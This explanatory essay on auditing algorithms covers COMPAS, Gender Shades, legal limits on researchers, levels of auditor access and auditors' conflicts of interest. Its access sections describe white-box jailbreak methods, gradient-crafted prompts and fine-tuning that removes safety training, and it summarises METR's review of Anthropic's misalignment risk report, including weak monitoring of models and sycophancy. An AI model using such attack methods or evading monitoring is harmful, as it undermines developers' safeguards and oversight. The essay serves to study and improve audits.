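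The difference in false positive rates can still cause harm if a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose the label adds 30 days in jail. Among people who do not reoffend, black defendants would then spend on average 30 × (0.45 − 0.23), or 6.6, more days in jail than white defendants. If the label instead led to an offer of support, the people the tool wrongly scored low would have more reason to complain. The choice of standard should therefore depend on how the court uses the score.

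The data also have faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It found little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, but the mistake did affect the predictive values, so it undermines the figures behind Northpointe's defence more than those behind ProPublica's accusation. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police are quicker to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

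Researchers are still arguing about COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) contends that fairness constraints on such a tool do not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters", but people can disagree about which type matters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, although approximate fairness remains possible. An auditor therefore cannot avoid choosing among criteria by testing every known one.

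An audit's verdict depends on the standard the auditor chooses, so calling an algorithm "biased" or "unbiased" means little unless the reader knows that standard. ProPublica handled this better than many auditors do because it published the underlying counts and data. Its critics could calculate the measure they preferred, and readers could see that the disagreement was mostly about values.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up

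An audit can also mislead by averaging results across people whom a system treats very differently. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type.

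Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each company's errors.

*Gender Shades* analysed South Africa separately to check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's photographs were of good quality and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The same pattern appeared there, and all of Microsoft's errors involved darker-skinned women.

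The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
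| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. The audit probably had an effect, given this timing and that the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their systems on these photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Five companies are also too few to rule out other explanations.

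IBM's own figure also depended heavily on which classifications it counted. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, but it included only classifications in which its software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up counted all classifications and found an error rate of 17%.

These results are out of date, since they describe products from 2017 and 2018 and IBM left the face recognition market in 2020. Improvement on this task also did not show how well face recognition worked on other tasks. In 2019 NIST tested software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

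### A crowd audit of AI agents

Most bias audits examine a few prominent uses of AI, such as hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday decisions instead. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had the language model GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable choices. In one, a parent has to decide whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse.

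They then had the model play 20 different characters from each demographic group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and counted the choices. From 804 combinations of an activity with one of these three dimensions, they found 506 cases in which the groups made significantly different choices. In scenarios about how to communicate with an organisation, for example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose a formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, black and Asian characters.

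The researchers were searching for bias, so the 506 cases do not show how common it is. If a scenario showed no significant difference, they could have the model write another, up to three times, and they did not correct their significance tests for these retries. Even if the model had no bias, a 5% test would produce about 40 false alarms in 804 single attempts, and up to about 150 if every combination without a significant result got three more attempts. Some of the cases are therefore probably flukes, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

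At the next stage, in August and October 2026, 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose which more urgently needed a review, making 8,010 choices in all. They favoured cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and cases in which every character from a group had made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups mattered less to them.

Participants also shared some of the stereotypes they were judging. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another thought it realistic. Crowds can notice harms that experts overlook, but they can also accept biases that their members share.

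This audit was more user-assisted than user-led, since the researchers decided what to test and the participants only ranked the results. A user-led audit would start with people's own experience of a system and let them choose what to investigate. The audit was also about invented characters, so it does not show that an agent treats its actual users this way.

### Harms, causes and clean results

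Outsiders are good at showing that a harm occurs. *Gender Shades* found that IBM's software misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women in the test. The finding did not depend on IBM's honesty, and no description of the company's development process could have disproved it.

Explaining the harm is usually much harder than detecting it. *Gender Shades* suggests that darker-skinned women's faces were less well represented in the training data, but none of the companies had disclosed what data they used. ProPublica found that, after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, but it could not say which parts of the questionnaire or formula produced the difference. The cause may matter little to a defendant, but an engineer needs to know it to fix the fault.

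Outsiders can seldom show that a harm is absent. They may have tested the wrong groups or the wrong inputs, and with black-box access they cannot check for anything their tests did not trigger. For instance, the Eticas Foundation found that researchers had shown face recognition to be less accurate for women and people of colour, but had not tested it on people whose disabilities affect their appearance. A good result for women would not have shown that the technology worked for people with such disabilities.

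### Terms of service and legal threats

Many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, two of the main audit methods. For years, researchers in the United States feared that breaking these terms was also a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and some prosecutors had read the law broadly.

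In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two of them planned to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

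The ruling was helpful, but it does not bind other courts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, but left open whether a written term alone can put part of a computer system off limits. Neither decision stops a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's account.

Companies have cut off outside researchers' access and taken them to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had donated. Facebook said the project endangered users' privacy. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but even a successful defence can be expensive for a small organisation.

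Birhane and colleagues observe that outside auditors are particularly exposed to retaliation because they publish their findings and have no formal protection. The Eticas Foundation advises auditors to study the law and the platform's terms before collecting data. This is sensible, but the company being audited writes those terms and so helps decide which audits look safe.

### Data access under Article 40

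The EU has gone further than the United States in giving researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two routes, both limited to very large platforms and search engines.

The first covers data that are already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. The platform must give access to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They may work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university.

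The second route covers internal data, and its detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to amend the request. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, so independent journalists do not qualify.

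Legal rights to data have not always given researchers access to it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms prohibited them from collecting public data independently.

Article 40 is still the most promising legal development for outside auditors of platforms, because it could let them study causes as well as effects. An auditor who could see which videos TikTok considered before recommending one would not have to guess how it chose. But Article 40 would not have helped ProPublica, because a court's risk score is not an online platform, and it does not cover hiring tools.

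### Which audits lead to consequences

An audit can produce good evidence that nobody acts on. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They looked for documented effects, such as a change to the system, a fine or a ban.

They found that most academic audits had no clear effect. Many researchers measured a problem and published the result without asking anyone to act on it. Among the studies that examined a particular product or model, 32.5% used some form of the word "bias" in the abstract, but only 14% mentioned "accountability".

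Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Another investigation helped to end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners and lawyers also got results, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic cuts to disabled people's benefits. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to end the use of two algorithms, one for school exam grades and one for visa applications.

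Birhane and colleagues attribute such successes less to the auditor's profession than to how the auditor designs and uses the audit. Effective auditors tend to name a specific target, make specific demands and work with the people affected. *Gender Shades* fits this description, since it named three companies and gave each a result it could improve. COMPAS is a less straightforward case, because the influence the review describes is mainly on later audits, not on the courts that use the score.

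The comparison is uneven because the review sampled academic work broadly but took its journalism from two of the outlets best known for these investigations. A review of ordinary technology reporting might also have found few consequences. The reviewers relied on published accounts of impact, which are easier to find for a lawsuit than for a quiet change to a product. One of them, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, had co-written the *Gender Shades* follow-up, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence in favor of naming companies.

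Publishing a number was not enough to end the Idaho benefit cuts or the Facebook advertising tool. Both ended after somebody put the evidence before a court or government department with the power to act. Before starting an audit, an academic may gain more from finding a partner who can help do this than from refining the fairness metric.

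## What each level of access lets an auditor show

Adversarial auditors can examine only what a system reveals to outsiders. Auditors with access granted by a company or required by law can see more, and the kind of access determines which claims they can test.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim this makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Collect what the system has already produced | A shopping site usually lists its own products first |
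| Black-box | Submit chosen inputs | A hiring tool rejects a CV under a woman's name that it accepts under a man's |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | See the scores or probabilities behind an output | A slightly higher cutoff would exclude far more women than men |
| White-box | Inspect, attack and retrain the model | A chatbot lacks a dangerous ability and is not just refusing to use it |
| Training data, documents and staff | Read records and ask questions | The company knew about a fault before release |

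An auditor with the access in the last row may not have the access in the other rows. For example, an auditor may read a company's documents and interview its staff without running its models, as in the AstraZeneca audit.

### Public outputs and black-box queries

An auditor who sees only public outputs can show what a system did. For example, by recording a shopping site's results for a month, the auditor can show that the site's own products usually came first. To learn whether they would still come first with worse reviews, the auditor needs black-box access to change the reviews and check the results again.

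People who want to challenge a decision about themselves face the same limit. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS although the defendant could not verify his score. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a right to rerun such a decision with changed inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to the model's internals. With that right, Loomis could have checked how much each questionnaire answer affected his score.

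Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, the challengers won 101 of the 109 where they had some evidence about the system and 1 of the 11 where they had none. These figures probably overstate how much access helps. Stewart warns of selection effects, and the coding may add to them. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, so well-prepared cases were more likely to be counted that way.

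### Scores, probabilities and weights

Suppose a hiring tool tells recruiters only "advance" or "reject", but calculates a score from 0 to 100 and advances everyone with at least 70. Black-box tests might show that it advances half of the men and half of the women. An auditor who could see the scores might also find that most of the successful men got more than 80 and most of the successful women between 70 and 75. If the employer raised the cutoff to 76, the tool would then reject most of the women it now advances. If the tool showed recruiters its scores, the scores would be ordinary outputs, and black-box access would be enough.

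Probabilities are similarly useful for chatbots. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose that the three words of a harmful reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, each given the words before it. The chance of the whole reply is:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If a model gives a particular reply to a prompt about once in 10,000 tries, an auditor with black-box access would have to send the prompt about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the reply's probability directly. But the result covers only the reply's exact wording, and a model can usually say the same thing in many ways.

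White-box access allows much stronger attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a system fail. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the output, and repeatedly make the change that pushes the system furthest towards failure, rather than trying changes at random. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, report that this works much better on image systems than unguided search. This method is harder to use with text because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

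White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model, which means training it further. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a black-box auditor can't easily tell whether it lacks the information or was trained to withhold it. A white-box auditor can fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples and ask again. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which this removed almost all of a model's safety training. If the model then gives accurate instructions that were not in the examples, it probably had the information before the auditor fine-tuned it.

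The difference matters if someone steals the model weights or the company publishes them. It also matters if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, though an auditor may then be able to run the test as a customer.

### Training data, documents and staff

Some claims are about the developer's decisions, and testing the model cannot settle them. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, its formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider might have noticed that angry posts ranked high, but would have needed the formula to know that the company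 had chosen this weight.

Auditors with access to training data can also find faults directly. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related material earlier checks had missed. But a clean dataset does not show that a model is safe or fair because, as Cen and Alur point out, developers can train very different models on the same data, depending on the model's design and how they train it.

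Access to documents helps an auditor little if nobody wrote them, and even full access does not help reconstruct a decision that left no record. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that many organisations lack effective logs of what their systems did.

### The argument against relying on black-box audits

By early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the most advanced models had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in a paper that year that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot gives only harmless answers, the model itself may be safe, or a filter may be blocking its dangerous replies.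 The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

Black-box methods are also poor at explaining failures. An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the model's explanation often does not match how it produced the answer. The developer may then train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying fault.

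The paper reviews earlier research rather than reporting an experiment in which auditors examined the same system at several levels of access. Its evidence on attacks is strong. For example, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an openly available model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Black-box auditors can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box methods, although this approach finds only weaknesses that the open and closed models share.

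White-box access clearly helps auditors find faults, but so far the evidence that it can help rule them out is weaker. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot panders to its users' views. An auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. That would be better evidence than sample conversations, but the auditor might just have built a poor classifier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

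Casper and colleagues also fear that black-box audits will become the accepted standard and give the public false confidence. They cite Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but this is a reason to give auditors the model as well as the code.

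### Matching access to the claim

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it produces evidence about the model people will use. They compare it to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the model weights could also inspect every component. They suggest deciding whether an audit needs more access by writing the claim as a statistical hypothesis.

They express a requirement as a function *g*, which measures how far a system *f* is from meeting it. The system complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less. If a rule says that a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points, then:

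*g*(*f*) = |men's rate − women's rate| − 5

With rates of 50% and 40%, *g*(*f*) is 5, so the tool breaks the rule. But if the auditor has seen only 100 men and 100 women, these rates are estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 4 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's.

The verdict then depends on which side has the burden of proof. The evidence is too uncertain to settle whether the tool complies, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the company has to prove it. Presuming compliance rewards a company for handing over few records, since a small sample rarely proves anything, while requiring proof gives it a reason to provide more. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same two rates, the range would shrink to 8.6–11.4 points, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

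Black-box access is generally enough to support a claim about rates, if the test applicants resemble the real ones. It is not enough to confirm that a chatbot will never explain how to make a poison, because that depends on its worst answer to any possible prompt. White-box attacks make the search for a bad answer much more thorough. Checking a claim that a developer has made its model "unlearn" someone's personal data may require knowing how the model works. A claim about the developer's intentions requires documents or witnesses.

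Cen and Alur, like Casper and colleagues, accept that black-box audits have blind spots, so they disagree less than it might seem. Cen and Alur add that full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because regulators cannot design a new audit for every system. That seems right for routine checks against a narrow rule, but Casper and colleagues have the better case for the most capable models, where the important claims are about rare and severe failures.

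### Supervised access

Companies have real reasons to refuse deeper access. Someone who stole the model weights could run the model without its safeguards. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Training data may contain personal information. White-box tests can also cost more, because they need specialists and may need changes for each new design, while the same black-box test can work on many models.

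Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use a model's internals without taking a copy. In one arrangement, the auditor writes a test on a mock version of the model and sends it to the company, which runs it on the real model and returns the results. The weights stay on the company's servers, but the results can still reveal them. If part of a model multiplies its input by a secret weight, and the auditor sees that an input of 2 produces 6, the weight must be 3. Enough results of this kind might allow someone to reconstruct much of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes.

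Auditors can also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and the Illinois act lets AI developers require auditors to read sensitive files on site. Confidentiality clauses and legal penalties, which are normal in financial auditing, also protect sensitive information. Casper and colleagues add that a company already trusts its employees with these secrets, and that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because competitors regularly recruit them.

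Supervised access through site visits or special software addresses concerns about leaks well, but it is expensive, and designing software that is both flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024. Supervision also lets the company see what the auditor is testing and refuse requests. Auditors should publish a list of refused requests, or readers may assume that untested areas had no problems.

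### Five years of records from an employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows what an auditor can learn from an organisation's internal records. The audit covered Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a list of candidates, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

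The agency supplied about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record linked a candidate to a vacancy and showed how far the candidate got. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of job were less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
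|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gap in full-time jobs is the clearest example of a finding that needed inside access. A comparison of total hires would have missed it, and so would queries to TalentClue, because the agency's analysts made the shortlists themselves. The auditors needed records of each stage that included the candidate's sex and the job's hours. The salary figures are less reliable because men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% overall but below 10% in every salary band, which means the salary comparison leaves out some records in which men did better.

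Because the data covered five years, the audit could also show that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate halved, from about 18% to 9%, as competition for jobs apparently increased. If both men's and women's rates had halved, the gap would still have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well.

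The auditors could not explain the disparities. Neither they nor the agency had access to TalentClue's matching method or to any fairness tests by its vendor. The analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or which search terms they used. The data also contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience. The cause could lie with the candidates, the software, the analysts or some combination. Black-box access to TalentClue would have helped separate these possibilities, because the auditors could have run the same searches on matched profiles of men and women.

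The auditors also could not explain why the records contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people or excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Documents can also change an auditor's view of a company that has already published a lot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues, among other things, that the company's Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

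*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

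These judgements are compatible, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But the reviewers' own reason for accepting the low rating will become weaker as models become more capable, so the rating is little evidence about later models.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Queries to Claude would not have revealed this, because the monitoring happens inside the company. But reviewers who work only from a company's account cannot check that account by testing the models.

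Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during the publication process. They describe their access and terms at the start of the review, so readers can take these into account.

A second review in November had much broader access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the broader access may not explain this more critical finding.

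Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Other auditors should ask for the same right, because it lets a company protect its secrets while allowing readers to know that some evidence is missing.

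## Internal and external auditors, and who pays them

METR could read Anthropic's unpublished evidence because Anthropic allowed it to. Auditors usually see little unless they depend on the auditee in a similar way.

Internal auditors have the best access. They can question the engineers, test a product before its release, and sometimes delay that release. But the organization they audit pays their salaries and usually lets them publish little. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, notes that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, though Google maintained that one of them had resigned. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Even without such pressure, internal auditors tend to look for problems that worry customers and regulators. For example, a company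 that makes policing software thinks first of the police who use it and may neglect the people they police.

Contracted auditors can negotiate access that outsiders do not get, and they have other clients if they lose one. But the audited company still chooses and pays them, and often sets the scope and controls the report. Raji and colleagues argue that if little action is required afterwards, an audit on those terms may be no different in practice from one the company carries out itself.

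Outside auditors have no obligations to the organization they audit, but they mostly have to work from a system's outputs. They also have their own interests, such as finding a story for a newspaper or winning support for a campaign group, and neither kind of organization gains much from reporting that a system works well.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether payment affects an auditor's findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the standard arrangement, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator. The researchers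 randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the rest on the old one.

The new arrangement made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the standard arrangement, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty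 between firms don't fully explain the result.

Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The legal limits had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that these plants now expected the regulator to learn about serious violations.

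The plants got the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save effort by making up readings.

### How far the result carries over to algorithms

An auditor of algorithms who depends on the auditee for the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor of plant emissions in Gujarat, but the remedy used there is harder to apply to algorithms. A plant's emissions can be measured against a legal limit, so a second technician can repeat the measurement and expose a false report. Only some algorithm audits can be checked this way. If an auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.85 for a hiring tool, a second auditor can recalculate it from the same records. If the true ratio is 0.70, the first auditor will have trouble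 explaining the difference.

Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, so a different result from a repeat check would not show that either auditor had been lenient. The developer may also have changed the model between the two visits, so somebody would have to preserve the version that the first auditor tested.

Random assignment also works best when there are many similar organizations to audit and many competent auditors. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and few auditors know how to examine them. A lottery might send a specialist in hiring software to a developer whose main risk is that its models could help someone make biological weapons. The audits of the plants in Gujarat were also mandatory, whereas a company that dislikes the auditor assigned to a voluntary audit can go without one.

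The experiment is therefore a good model for compulsory audits of measurable things, such as the bias audits that New York City requires. For broader audits, it is strong evidence of the problem but much weaker evidence that assigning auditors and paying them centrally would solve it.

### Other business and long acquaintance

Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world when it audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid it for consulting as well as auditing, and Raji and colleagues note that many people blame those fees, and the fear of losing them, for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In response, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The case casts doubt on the argument, sometimes made by large auditing firms, that they have too much reputation at stake to please a client.

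The same pattern appears in vehicle emissions testing. Car owners who can choose a testing station favour lenient ones, and stations with more chances to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. However, Raji and colleagues also cite research on expert reports for companies facing takeover bids, which found that the prospect of other business did not lower the reports' quality.

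A long relationship with a client affects auditors in much the same way as doing other business with it. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But auditors also learn from repeated visits, and a new auditor could need months to understand the data behind advertising on a large platform. In financial auditing, US law makes the partner in charge step aside after some years but lets the firm stay. Research has found few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, so a new partner may notice errors the old one missed. Changing the individual seems a sensible compromise for AI audits too, because requiring a new firm could leave a developer with nobody qualified to hire.

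### A survey of algorithm auditors

Algorithm auditors have fewer professional rules than accountants to protect them from such pressures. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithm audits. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed 10 leading figures in the field. They found that without common standards, claims that a product had been audited were hard to verify, whoever the auditor was.

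They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and a larger role for the people a system is most likely to harm. They also recommend evaluating auditors, and possibly accrediting them.

The survey came from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for more accountability, and many of the people it surveyed stood to gain from compulsory audits. Their support for a law requiring audits is therefore not very strong evidence that the law would work. The recommendation to disclose findings is more persuasive because disclosure would expose auditors' own work to criticism.

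### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue's audit shows why disclosure matters. The company sells software that assesses job candidates from video interviews, and critics had attacked its use of facial analysis. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, and publicised ORCAA's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

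The audit had looked at one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, so it did not establish that HireVue's other assessments were fair. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope of the audit and all public communication about the results, and people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. A reader who noticed that the publicity did not match the report could not freely quote the passages that showed this.

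Critics also thought that the emphasis on fairness drew attention away from whether the software could identify good employees at all. The complaint is reasonable, because a tool that scored candidates at random would advance men and women at about the same rate but be useless to an employer.

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to claim more trustworthiness than the audit shows. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to "greenwashing", in which a company takes trivial steps to look environmentally responsible. The audit itself can be honest. ORCAA may have answered its narrow question competently, and the problem was presenting the answer as if it covered a much wider question.

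Companies can also misuse an outsider's method. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had obtained its photographs.

The German Marshall Fund's case study is a civil rights audit of Facebook, which the company commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. In an 89-page report published in 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights" and criticised its handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals, though it was not obliged to adopt any.

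"Audit-washing" seems too harsh a word for this case, because the public could read the criticism and the auditors plainly had not written what their client wanted to hear. The audit was weak because nobody could enforce it. It also had no fixed standard, so readers could not tell how Facebook compared with other companies.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

A calculation with invented figures helps to compare the remedies. An auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one client and expects to keep the client for five more years. A negative opinion has a 60% chance of ending the relationship. The average cost of giving one is:

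0.6 × 5 × $1 million = $3 million

An auditor who cares only about money, and who would lose $3 million by giving a negative opinion, will give an undeserved clean one unless the expected penalty is more than $3 million. If an undeserved clean opinion has a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be above $3 million / 0.02, or $150 million. If repeat checks raise the chance to 30%, that threshold falls to $10 million. If a regulator assigns and pays the auditor, a negative opinion no longer costs the auditor anything, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

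| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Keeps out unqualified auditors and gives the rest a licence to lose | The auditee can still pick the most lenient accredited auditor |
| Oversight board | Makes it more likely that someone discovers a bad audit | The auditor still needs the auditee's business |
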